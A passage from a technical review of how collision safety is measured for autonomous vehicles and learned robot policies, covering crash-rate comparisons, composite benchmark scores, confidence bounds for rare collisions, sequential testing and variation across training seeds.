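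Estimates for the smaller categories are much less certain. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but this was based on three crashes, and the interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's newer data cover over five times the mileage and show 86% fewer cyclist injury crashes than the benchmark.

Fatal crashes are rarer still. Teoh and colleagues found none involving a driverless Waymo, but human drivers would have averaged only about 1.1 over the same distance, so they would have had none about a third of the time. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury figures but doesn't report them separately, because it considers its mileage too low to show a statistically significant difference. Readers would still be better off seeing the count with a wide interval. The mileage needed for a firm claim depends on the fatal-crash rate it has to rule out.

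### The RAVE checklist

The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist gives researchers fifteen shared recommendations for making these comparisons in studies of crashes that have already happened. The checklist asks them to match crash definitions and driving conditions, quantify uncertainty, describe the fleet and its data sources, and document each analytical decision. When a bias remains, they should test how much it matters or make the assumption that is less favourable to the automated system. The working group included employees of Waymo and Cruise as well as insurers and academics, so the checklist reflects agreement among experts, some of whom had a stake in the results.

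Scanlon and colleagues recommend reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. A gain of 250,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate of a system that starts at 250,000, but cuts the rate by a quarter for one that starts at 750,000.

They also urge caution in using minor crashes to predict severe ones, because the causes can differ. Waymo's record varies by type of crash, with 96% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark at intersections but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones. The total number of crashes could fall without severe crashes becoming rarer, as could also happen with the mostly recoverable collisions in *RT-SAFE*.

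### An operator that published less

In a blog post, Cruise compared its first million miles with human ride-hail driving in San Francisco. The underlying study put the human rate at one crash per 15,414 miles, or one per 85,027 miles counting only impacts at 5 mph or more. The choice of severity threshold therefore changes the human benchmark more than fivefold. A higher human rate makes any driverless fleet look better, and *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticises the study for using a higher rate for the whole city than the one the study had established with high confidence for a small area.

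Teoh and colleagues found that Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that might have warranted a police report, compared with Waymo's 64. They couldn't compare the companies' crash rates because operators other than Waymo publish little or no mileage. About 35% of all Cruise's reported crashes might have warranted a police report, compared with 18% of Waymo's, but these percentages don't show whether Cruise had more severe crashes per mile or just fewer minor ones.

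Even identifying the driverless crashes in the federal data is difficult because companies label them differently. When a car drives itself, Waymo enters "none" for the operator type, while Cruise entered "remote". Jang found that selecting only "none" for 2021 to 2024 returned 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

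## Should collisions be folded into a single score?

Leaderboards have to rank policies, so their organisers usually combine collisions with progress, comfort and other measures in one number. The formula determines how many collisions a faster or smoother policy can have and still rank first.

### Five ways to combine them

Let $q_i$ be a quality score from 0 to 1 for episode $i$, based on things like progress and comfort. As before, $V_i$ is 1 if the episode includes a collision, and $S_i$ is 1 if the robot reaches its goal. Suppose policy A is cautious and scores 0.90 for quality in every episode, but collides in 1% of them. Policy B scores 0.99 but collides in 10%. Both always reach the goal.

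| Method | Formula | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | mean of $0.5\,q_i + 0.5\,(1-V_i)$ | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| Multiplier that zeroes the score | mean of $q_i\,(1-V_i)$ | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| Multiplier that halves the score | mean of $q_i\,(1-0.5\,V_i)$ | 89.6 | 94.1 |
| Pass or fail | mean of $S_i\,(1-V_i)$ | 99 | 90 |
| Hard threshold beside a score | mean of $q_i$, if at most 2% of episodes have a collision | 90 | rejected |
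| Two separate numbers | mean of $q_i$; mean of $V_i$ | 90; 1% | 99; 10% |

The scoring method determines whether A wins, B wins or they tie. Even zeroing the score after a collision leaves B tied with A, which collides a tenth as often. The pass-or-fail row is the safe success rate, which favours A because it ignores quality.

### The rules in CARLA, nuPlan and NAVSIM

The main driving benchmarks all use multipliers. CARLA is an open simulator whose leaderboard sends a simulated car along set routes. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the current rules, the score for each route is

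$$\text{driving score} = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where $R$ is the percentage of the route completed, $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$, and $c_j$ is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle, 0.60 for a fixed object and 0.40 for running a red light. Hitting one pedestrian therefore halves the score. The final score is the average over all routes.

nuPlan starts its simulations from recorded human driving. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, score each scenario as

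$$\text{score} = M \cdot \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 5\,\text{progress} + 4\,\text{speed limit} + 2\,\text{comfort}}{16}$$

where TTC measures whether the car keeps enough time to collision. *LLM-Assist* (2024) summarises the official rules for the multiplier $M$. It is zero if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, hits several objects such as traffic cones, leaves the drivable area, goes more than 6 metres into oncoming traffic, or makes too little progress. Hitting a single object halves the score.

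NAVSIM scores a four-second plan for a recorded scene. Papers still report both of its versions, as *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) does:

$$\text{v1} = \text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

$$\text{v2} = \text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\text{DDC}\cdot\text{TLC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{LK}+2\,\text{HC}+2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

NC is 0 after an at-fault collision with another road user, 0.5 after one with a static object, and 1 otherwise. The other multipliers cover the drivable area (DAC), driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC). The averaged terms are progress (EP), time to collision, lane keeping (LK) and comfort (C, HC and EC).

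Version 2 also ignores a violation if the human who drove the recorded scene committed it too (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025, *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*). This allows the car to cross briefly into the opposite lane to pass an obstacle if the human did the same. The filter also applies to collisions, so if a labelling error makes the human appear to hit something, a policy that would have crashed in that scene is not penalised.

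### How averaging undoes the penalty

A zeroing multiplier means that no amount of progress can make up for a crash in the same scene. But the benchmark then averages over scenes, and better driving elsewhere can make up for it. If $c$ is the collision rate and $\bar q$ is the average quality of the episodes without a collision, then

$$\text{average score} = (1-c)\,\bar q$$

In NAVSIM v1, progress makes up five twelfths of $\bar q$. For an otherwise near-perfect car, 2.4 extra percentage points of progress therefore offset one more crash per 100 scenes.

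In CARLA, progress offsets collisions more easily because a collision only reduces the score. Suppose one policy completes 90% of every route without hitting anything, and another completes every route but hits a pedestrian on one route in five. With no other infractions, both score 90.

*FlowR2A* (2026), for example, describes a driving model that takes a target score as an input and drives more aggressively when the target is higher. On NAVSIM v1, raising the target from 0.90 to 1.00 increased progress from 75.9 to 88.4 and lowered the no-collision score from 98.9 to 98.0. The loss from collisions nearly doubled, yet the overall score rose from 87.1 to 89.6. In another test, which varied how the model chose among 60 candidate plans, two settings tied at an overall score of 92.8, with no-collision scores of 98.8 and 99.0. The setting with the best no-collision score, 99.1, had a lower overall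 score of 92.6. These last differences are small, but they are about as large as the gaps that papers report as improvements.

Participants also learn to exploit a scoring formula. CARLA's previous rules, *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, multiplied the score by 0.60 for each collision with a vehicle. Some teams found that they could score higher by ending a route early, so CARLA changed the penalty in March 2025. For example, a car might hit four vehicles, evenly spaced along a route. Under the old rules, it scored 18 if it stopped halfway, after two collisions, and 13 if it finished. Under the current rules, it scores 21 for stopping and 26 for finishing. The change removed the incentive to stop in this example, but the car now scores more for driving on and hitting two more vehicles. Stopping early can still raise the score in other cases. A car that has driven 60% of a route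 without infractions scores 60 if it stops there, but 50 if it finishes and hits a pedestrian on the way.

### Counting any violation as a failure

A pass-or-fail measure avoids these exchange rates by giving no credit for an unsafe episode. In October 2026, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, proposed one for organisations that buy a policy from a vendor and can't inspect its code. An episode $\tau$ fails if the policy doesn't complete the task or if its total safety cost exceeds a budget $d$:

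$$F(\tau) = 1 \;\text{ if }\; \text{not Goal}(\tau) \;\text{ or }\; C(\tau) > d, \qquad \text{URM} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\tau} F(\tau)$$

The unified reliability metric (URM) counts early termination as a failure because a policy could otherwise avoid violations by ending its episodes immediately.

GS and colleagues trained twelve policies, using four algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and ran each for 10,000 episodes. A policy passed if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate (a Clopper–Pearson bound at 90% confidence) was at most 5%. Two passed. The table shows six of the twelve:

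| Task | Algorithm | Task failed | Over safety budget | Either | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (running) | TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | fail |
| Ant (running) | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | pass |
| Car (navigation) | PPO | 0.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% | fail |
| Car (navigation) | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.1% | 3.7% | 13.7% | 14.5% | fail |
| Car (navigation) | TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | fail |
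| Point (navigation) | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | pass |

The combined measure changes the decision for only one policy, TRPO-Lagrangian on the car task. This policy would pass separate 5% limits on task failures and violations, but its combined failure rate is just over 5%. For the other eleven policies, separate limits would have led to the same decision and also shown which kind of failure was responsible.

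Tests with sensor noise give a better reason to count unfinished tasks. When GS and colleagues added noise to the observations of the PPO car, its violation rate fell from 19.5% to 13.8%, but its task failure rate rose from 0% to 80.7%. The combined rate was 83.7%. Someone looking only at the violation rate might conclude that the noise had helped.

"Any violation" is also less strict than it sounds, because a robot could spend 100 time steps in a hazard and still pass. The tests used a budget of 100, four times the limit of 25 used to train the Lagrangian policies. As in the other Safety-Gymnasium tests, the costs mostly reflect speeding or time in marked zones, not serious harm. GS and colleagues also used only one training seed for each algorithm and task.

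### A weighted score with a zero-collision rule

Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, a simulated test suite for industrial robot arms, combines a weighted sum with hard thresholds. The sum, called the confidence score, runs from 0 to 100:

$$\text{score} = 0.30\,\text{SR} + 0.20\,\text{CT} + 0.25\,\text{CC} + 0.15\,\text{EC} + 0.10\,\Delta$$

The terms of the score are grasp success, cycle time, collisions, performance on edge cases, and a comparison with a baseline. Separately, a policy must meet five requirements to pass: at least 92% grasp success, no collisions, at most 3% of objects dropped, and limits on cycle time and missed grasps.

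Kim tested seven learned policies on 68 scenarios, and none completed any of them. Their scores ranged from 1 to 49, while a scripted controller that completed all 68 scored 76. The highest-scoring learned policy, a fine-tuned version of GR00T, missed every grasp. It earned all 25 points for avoiding collisions and more for its short cycle time of 2.2 seconds, even though it never completed the task. The hard threshold on success correctly rejects this policy, but someone reading only the score might think it was about two thirds as good as the scripted controller.

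The collision term also doesn't distinguish a few collisions from many, because any collision removes all 25 points. The original GR00T had 8 collisions and a policy called SmolVLA had 66, and both scored 1. A policy that collides but is otherwise perfect would still score 75, one point below the scripted controller, but the requirement of zero collisions would rule it out.

That requirement is easy to understand and rules out trading safety for speed, but its strictness depends on the length of the test. A policy with a true collision rate of 1% has about an even chance of completing 68 scenarios without a collision and almost no chance of completing 1,000, so a vendor would do better with a short test. Kim's rule also counts any contact between the arm and a non-target object, however light. The experiments don't show how well the rule works, since all seven learned policies would have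 failed on grasp success anyway.

### Do scores agree with human judgements of danger?

Another single score is *average displacement error*, the mean distance between the planned path and the path a good human driver took. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, compared this error, measured over five seconds, with human judgements in 151 unusual driving scenes from a Waymo dataset. The dataset also has a *rater feedback score*, with a maximum of 10, which compares a plan with paths that people have rated.

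Annotators compared the planner's path with the human driver's in each scene and decided whether the planner's added a threat. A group of AI agents then sorted the threats into 32 categories, and people reviewed the results.

| Planner | Average displacement error | Plans with any added threat | Plans with an added collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
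| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

Poutine stayed closest to the human path but added threats most often, while RAP strayed furthest and added them least often. This makes sense because direction matters as much as distance. Moving half a metre off the human path is dangerous if it brings the vehicle closer to a cyclist, but may be harmless if it takes the vehicle further away. Within a single planner's results, larger displacements tended to go with more threats, so displacement is somewhat useful, but it is a poor way to compare planners.

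Rater scores did no better. Even in the highest-scoring group, 40% of plans added a threat. In one scene, the human driver yielded to a cyclist, but a plan that failed to yield got a perfect 10 because the top-rated reference path didn't yield either.

These percentages reflect annotators' judgements of planned paths that nobody drove, so they are not crash rates. Sun and colleagues told annotators to flag any plausible future risk, and the most common kind of threat was low-quality driving. The judgements also depend on who makes them. Three researchers on the project agreed fairly well, but two outside annotators, who had less training in the method, were less consistent. With only three planners, the reversed ranking could be partly luck. There is stronger evidence that a good displacement or rater score doesn't rule out a dangerous plan.

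### When a single score is worth having

The best argument for a composite score is that authors can't easily leave collisions out of it. If a paper reports speed and collisions separately, its abstract can mention speed and omit collisions. A leaderboard also needs a ranking, and two separate numbers often don't provide one, as with policies A and B.

But the weights are value judgements, and no experiment can show that they are right. Under CARLA's coefficients, hitting two pedestrians counts the same as running five red lights, since both cut the score to a third. *nuReasoning* (2026), a benchmark with a similar formula, calls its default weights "a domain-motivated operating point, not a uniquely optimal choice". The weights can also affect how cars drive. *CaRL* (2025) describes a policy whose developers changed its training reward to match nuPlan's weights and maximise its score there.

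Agreement between composite scores also doesn't show that either one measures safety. Cao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between a reduced version of their NAVSIM score and nuPlan's score across 83 planners. That is good evidence that the test requiring less computation can replace the other for ranking. But both scores mix collisions with progress and comfort, so they could agree closely even if neither was good at detecting rare crashes.

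Benchmarks can rank policies by a single score and still report what went wrong. CARLA reports each type of infraction per kilometre alongside the driving score. *nuPlan-R* (2025) adds the share of scenarios with a score above zero, and the share in which every core measure exceeds 0.5. The above-zero share is closer to a count of serious failures, although a scenario can also score zero because the car made too little progress.

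Rare collisions need a separate count because they barely change the average score. If a policy improves from one crash in 1,000 episodes to one in 10,000, a score that goes to zero after a crash rises by at most 0.09 points out of 100. A table rounded to one decimal place might not show this tenfold reduction in crashes.

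## How many episodes are needed to bound a rare collision rate?

A 100-episode test can't reliably distinguish a policy that crashes once in 1,000 episodes from one that crashes once in 10,000, because it will probably contain no crashes in either case. The chance of seeing none is about 90% for the first policy and 99% for the second. A test with no crashes does rule out high crash rates, and a short calculation gives the upper bound.

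### After no collisions

Suppose a policy collides in a share $p$ of episodes, and the episodes are independent. The chance that all $n$ episodes are free of collisions is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. The 95% upper confidence bound is the collision rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

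The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Episodes, none with a collision | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The approximation is called the *rule of three*. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) credits it to a 1981 paper by Louis and a 1983 paper for doctors by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applies the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a major blood-vessel injury. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

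Robot trials are often as small as the smallest of those series. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports no collisions in 18 episodes on a real robot with a safety shield, which gives an upper bound of 15.3% on the collision rate. A robot that collides in 5% of episodes would still complete 18 without a collision about 40% of the time. Without the shield, the collision rate was 27.8%, presumably 5 episodes in 18. If the shield had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance a little under 5% of the time. The trials are therefore reasonable evidence that the shield helps, but very weak evidence that collisions are rare with it.

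Pooling tasks gives a smaller upper bound on the collision rate, but the bound applies only to the average across tasks. *CrossSafe* (2026), a simulated study of safety filters for robot arms, runs 50 episodes for each pairing of a task with a robot and averages some results over 20 pairings. If a filter had no collisions in those 1,000 episodes, the upper bound on its average rate would be about 0.3%. One pairing could still have a rate of 5.8% if the other 19 had rates of zero.

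The same arithmetic applies to Kim's requirement of zero collisions in 68 scenarios. Passing it bounds the collision rate at 4.3%, but only if the scenarios are a random sample of the robot's work. If the requirement instead set a maximum for the upper bound on the collision rate, running fewer scenarios would no longer make it easier to pass.

### After one or more collisions

The *Clopper–Pearson* bound extends the calculation to tests with collisions. After $k$ collisions in $n$ episodes, it is the rate at which $k$ or fewer would happen only 5% of the time:

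$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

Statistical software solves this directly, as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$. For rare collisions the bound is close to a constant divided by $n$:

| Collisions | 95% upper bound | Episodes to get below 1% | Episodes to get below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 473 | about 4,700 |
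| 2 | 6.3/n | 628 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 773 | about 7,800 |

A policy's true collision rate has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If the rate is 0.05%, half of a 0.1% limit, the policy has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 episodes without a collision. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%. A longer test of about 7,800 episodes that allows up to three collisions supports the same claim and raises the first policy's chance of passing to 46%. The tester has to set the number of episodes and the number of collisions allowed before the test begins.

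GS and colleagues tested policies in simulation, and one never exceeded its safety budget in 10,000 episodes. At their 90% confidence level, the upper bound on its rate of exceeding the budget would be about 0.023%. They report about 0.04% because they tested each policy under nine noise settings and split the 10% allowance for error among them, so that all nine bounds would hold together. Bounds reported for many tasks need a similar correction if they are all to hold together at the stated confidence level.

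Many papers instead use the normal approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. With an observed rate $\hat p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, so it is zero after a clean test. The table compares two-sided 95% intervals for a test of 300 episodes:

| Collisions | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.26% | 0% to 1.22% |
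| 1 | −0.32% to 0.99% | 0.06% to 1.86% | 0.01% to 1.84% |
| 3 | −0.13% to 2.13% | 0.34% to 2.90% | 0.21% to 2.89% |

When a test has no collisions, the normal approximation gives an interval of 0% to 0%, as if collisions could never happen. In other tests, its lower limit can be negative. Its 95% intervals also contain the true rate much less than 95% of the time. If a policy's true collision rate is 1%, then 37% of 100-episode tests will have no collisions, so at least 37% of the intervals will miss the true rate.

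The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals have nearly the same upper ends, and either is fine for most results tables. Clopper–Pearson has at least the stated confidence for every true rate and sample size, while Wilson has it only approximately. After a test with no collisions in n episodes, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is about 2.7/n instead of 3/n, and its actual confidence is about 93%. Clopper–Pearson is therefore the better choice when whether a policy passes depends on the bound.

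Authors also need to say whether a limit is one-sided or two-sided. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), points out that 20 successes in 20 trials give a one-sided upper limit of 13.9% on the failure rate. The two-sided interval extends to 16.8%.

Some statisticians prefer to combine the data with prior knowledge. In one of Winkler and colleagues' examples, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays without a serious reaction, and the old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. With a prior centred on the old agent's risk, the 95% limit falls to 0.11%. Winkler and colleagues argue that ignoring what is already known is less than candid, rather than cautious. They have a point, since few people would believe that a mature robot might crash in 15% of runs just because the latest test was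 short. But the lower limit in this example comes mostly from the prior, and retraining can change a policy in ways that its predecessor's record doesn't show. Even with priors meant to be neutral, upper limits after ten trials without an event range from almost zero to 23.8%. An author who uses a prior should also report the rule-of-three bound.

### Telling two policies apart

Comparing two low collision rates takes far more episodes than showing that one rate is low. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the rates and $\bar p$ their average. A standard formula for the number of episodes per policy is

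$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which is called *power*.

| Collision rates | Episodes per policy |
|---|---|
| 30% and 40% | 356 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
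| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

The first row matches the figure that Gao and colleagues give for success rates of 60% and 70%. In each of the last three rows, one policy's collision rate is twice the other's, but the number of episodes needed rises roughly tenfold each time collisions become ten times rarer. The comparison depends on the number of collisions, which in the third row would be about 23 for one policy and 46 for the other.

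With 50 episodes each, policies with collision rates of 1% and 2% are almost indistinguishable. The safer policy has fewer collisions in only about 47% of such comparisons. They tie in 35%, and the more dangerous policy has fewer collisions in the remaining 18%.

Running both policies from the same start states can reduce the number of episodes needed. *McNemar's test* uses only the pairs of episodes in which exactly one policy collides. In the best case, the other policy collides in every situation where the safer one does, and about 790 episodes per policy are enough to tell a 1% collision rate from 2%. Pairing saves almost no episodes if the two policies fail in unrelated situations. Telling 1% from 10% takes only about 100 episodes per policy, even without pairing.

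### Stopping early

Researchers usually see results as they come in, but stopping when the results look good invalidates a bound calculated for a fixed number of episodes. Suppose a team wants to claim with 95% confidence that a policy's collision rate is below 5%, which takes 59 episodes without a collision. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the policy passes 4.9% of the time, as intended. But if there is a collision, the team might run 34 more episodes, because one collision in 93 would also give a bound below 5%. If the policy fails again, the team could continue to 124 episodes, where two collisions are allowed, and then to 153, where three are. Each bound would be correct if the number of episodes had been fixed in advance, but the chance of passing at one of the four checks is about 11%. Without a limit on the number of checks, this policy would eventually pass.

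Restarting the count after each collision is worse. If the team blames every collision on a faulty setup and begins again, it has a 39% chance of getting 59 clean episodes in a row within ten attempts, which take fewer than 200 episodes on average.

Stopping early because of bad results is harmless when a pass requires no collisions. A team that plans 300 episodes and rejects the policy at the first collision can still claim an upper bound of 1% on the collision rate if all 300 finish without one. Stopping early also saves a lot of time on bad policies, since a policy with a 5% collision rate lasts about 20 episodes on average.

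*Sequential tests* allow repeated checks by making each one stricter. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed one called STEP for comparing success rates. The evaluator chooses a significance level and a maximum number of trials in advance. After each pair of trials, the evaluator either declares one policy better or continues. STEP spreads the permitted chance of a false result over all the checks. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

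Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present a more general test, N-SCORE, which also handles partial credit and continuous scores. It keeps a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, with scores $r_1$ for the new policy and $r_0$ for the old one, the measure becomes

$$X_{n+1} = \bigl(1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\bigr)\,X_n$$

where $\xi$ is a number from 0 to 1, chosen before the scores are known. If the new policy is no better, the measure doesn't grow on average, and a result called Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to 5%. The evaluator can therefore check after every trial and declare the new policy better if the measure reaches 20.

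On existing data from robot-arm tests, sequential methods that used only success and failure saved 20–25% of 500 hardware runs and 25–35% of 2,000 simulated runs. With partial credit, the savings rose to 40–45% on hardware and 70% in simulation. The savings depend on how different the policies are. In a ranking of four policies, N-SCORE separated the worst from the rest in fewer than 20 runs but needed hundreds to separate the other three.

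These savings may not carry over to rare collisions. The synthetic success-or-failure tests in the N-SCORE paper used differences of 10 to 50 percentage points. If a clean episode scores 1 and a collision scores 0, the evidence changes only when exactly one policy collides. For policies with collision rates of 1% and 2%, about 97% of pairs would leave the evidence unchanged. With $\xi$ fixed at 0.5, the new policy needs at least eight pairs in which only the old one collides. If the old policy collides in 2% of episodes, that takes about 400 pairs on average, even if the new policy never collides.

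Scoring minimum clearance instead of collisions would give some information in every episode. But N-SCORE compares averages, and the policy that collides more can have the higher average clearance. No stopping rule removes the need to observe enough collisions, although a test can make collisions more frequent by sampling dangerous situations more often and correcting the estimate for this.

### Episodes, encounters, hours and miles

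The denominator of a collision rate is the *exposure*, the amount of operation in which a collision could have happened. The rule of three applies to any unit of exposure if collisions occur independently at a steady rate. After $E$ hours or miles without a collision, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about $3/E$ per hour or mile.

The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, robot A makes quick trips through busy corridors, while robot B drives slowly and takes quiet routes:

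| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Hours | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Encounters with people | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Collisions | 200 | 300 |
| Collisions per 1,000 trips | 2 | 3 |
| Collisions per 1,000 hours | 20 | 12 |
| Collisions per 1,000 encounters | 1 | 6 |

B looks safer per hour only because it spends longer on each trip. A hospital that needs a fixed number of deliveries should use the rate per trip. A rate per encounter measures how well a robot handles people once it meets them, but not how well it avoids meeting them. Papers should report the collision count and every available exposure total, so that readers can calculate the rate they need.

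Paine, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets*, used encounters as the unit in a simulated study of uncrewed boats. The boats started around a 64-metre circle and all crossed it at once. Engineers designed the controllers, so this isn't a test of learned policies, but the counting works the same way. One controller followed rules based on the international regulations for avoiding collisions at sea. Another used a safety filter that adjusts the throttle and rudder on the assumption that other boats will make the worst possible move. The table gives results per 100,000 encounters, with upper bounds calculated from the counts:

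| Controller | Passes closer than 10 m | Collisions (closer than 3 m) | 95% upper bound on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 929 | 34 | 45 |
| Filter only | 174 | 0 | 3 |
| Rules and filter | 13 | 0 | 3 |

The last two controllers are easy to tell apart by their close passes but not by their collision counts. But close passes don't reliably predict the number of collisions. With rules only, about one close pass in 27 was a collision. At that ratio, the filter-only boats would have had about six collisions, and they had none.

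Measuring collisions per kilometre would make the filter-only boats look safer, because their detours made them travel 25% further per crossing than boats with nothing to avoid. The encounters also overlap, because a boat could face up to three others at once, so the true bounds are probably somewhat higher than 3. Paine and colleagues also ran three uncrewed boats and a crewed one on real water for about an hour, and describe the boats as avoiding each other. One hour without a collision rules out only rates above about three an hour.

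Bounding the rate of road deaths requires far more exposure. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate is lower than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the fleet would need about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing a 20% improvement would take more than 10 billion miles, because the fleet's record would have to include enough deaths to measure the difference.

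Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are close to the first figure, but they would support the claim only if nobody had died, and a national average is a poor benchmark for city streets. Showing a lower rate of less severe crashes takes much less driving. A fleet could show a rate below Waymo's human benchmarks after about 14 million miles with no serious-injury crashes, or after about 2 million miles with no airbag crashes.

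### Errors that no interval covers

All of these bounds assume independent episodes. Suppose a team runs 300 hardware episodes in 30 sessions of ten, and whether the robot collides depends entirely on how someone mounted the camera that day. The team then has 30 independent observations, so if it sees no collisions, its bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. Gao and colleagues recommend calculating uncertainty from whole sessions or sites when trials share a setup. Episodes from one trained policy also share whatever the policy learned in that training run.

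The bounds also apply only to the conditions that the test sampled. If glass doors appear in 1% of a robot's episodes in deployment but in none of its test episodes, and the robot always drives into them, its collision rate in deployment is at least 1%, no matter how many clean episodes the team ran. The navigation policy that passed the test by GS and colleagues, with an upper bound of 3.3%, failed in 68% of episodes when they added random noise to its observations and actions at the highest level they tried. Many of those failures may have been unfinished tasks rather than collisions, but the original bound did not indicate that they would occur.

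Recording errors matter more when the events are rare. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026), a simulated robot-arm test recorded a success within about 0.3 seconds in 5 of 200 scenes, before the policy had done anything meaningful. This happened in the same five scenes for every policy, so a policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. If a collision detector had a similar fault and the true collision rate were 0.1%, false collisions would far outnumber real ones. Missed collisions are more dangerous because they make a robot look safer than it is. If a detector misses half of the episodes with a collision, the bound after $n$ episodes with no recorded collisions is $6/n$ instead of $3/n$.

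Simulator error is harder to correct for, because its size is unknown until someone tests the real robot. A million simulated episodes without a collision would bound the simulator's collision rate below 0.0003%, but the real rate could be much higher if the simulator gets braking distances wrong. Small hardware tests may not reveal the error. The shielded robot in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* succeeded in 61.1% of its 18 real episodes, compared with 77.1% in simulation. The paper attributes the drop to differences between simulation and reality, such as tracking drift, but the 95% Wilson interval for the real result runs from about 39% to 80%, so the drop could also be due to chance.

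## How should differences between training seeds be reported?

The bounds in the previous section apply to one trained policy, and retraining with a different seed may give a much higher or lower collision rate. A paper with several seeds can therefore address both how safe each trained policy is and how reliably the method produces safe ones. Measuring that reliability more precisely takes more training runs, because more episodes only help measure the safety of each trained policy.

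A hospital that buys a robot with a fixed policy mainly needs to know how safe that policy is, but a company that retrains its policy every month also needs to know how often training produces an unsafe one.

### Ten seeds with 100 episodes each

Suppose a team trains ten policies and tests each for 100 episodes. Nine policies have no collisions, and the tenth collides in 20 episodes. The pooled collision rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%, but that figure describes none of the ten policies well. The tenth policy's collision rate is about 20% (95% Wilson interval 13% to 29%). If one training run in ten produces a policy like this, a company that retrains monthly will get one about every ten months.

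Treating the 1,000 episodes as independent gives a 95% interval of 1.3% to 3.1% for the pooled rate. This interval is far too narrow, because the result depends mostly on how many bad policies the ten training runs happened to produce. The pooled rate would have been 0% with no bad policies and about 4% with two.

For $S$ seeds with $E$ episodes each, the variance of the pooled rate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma^2}{S} + \frac{\overline{p_s(1-p_s)}}{S\,E}$$

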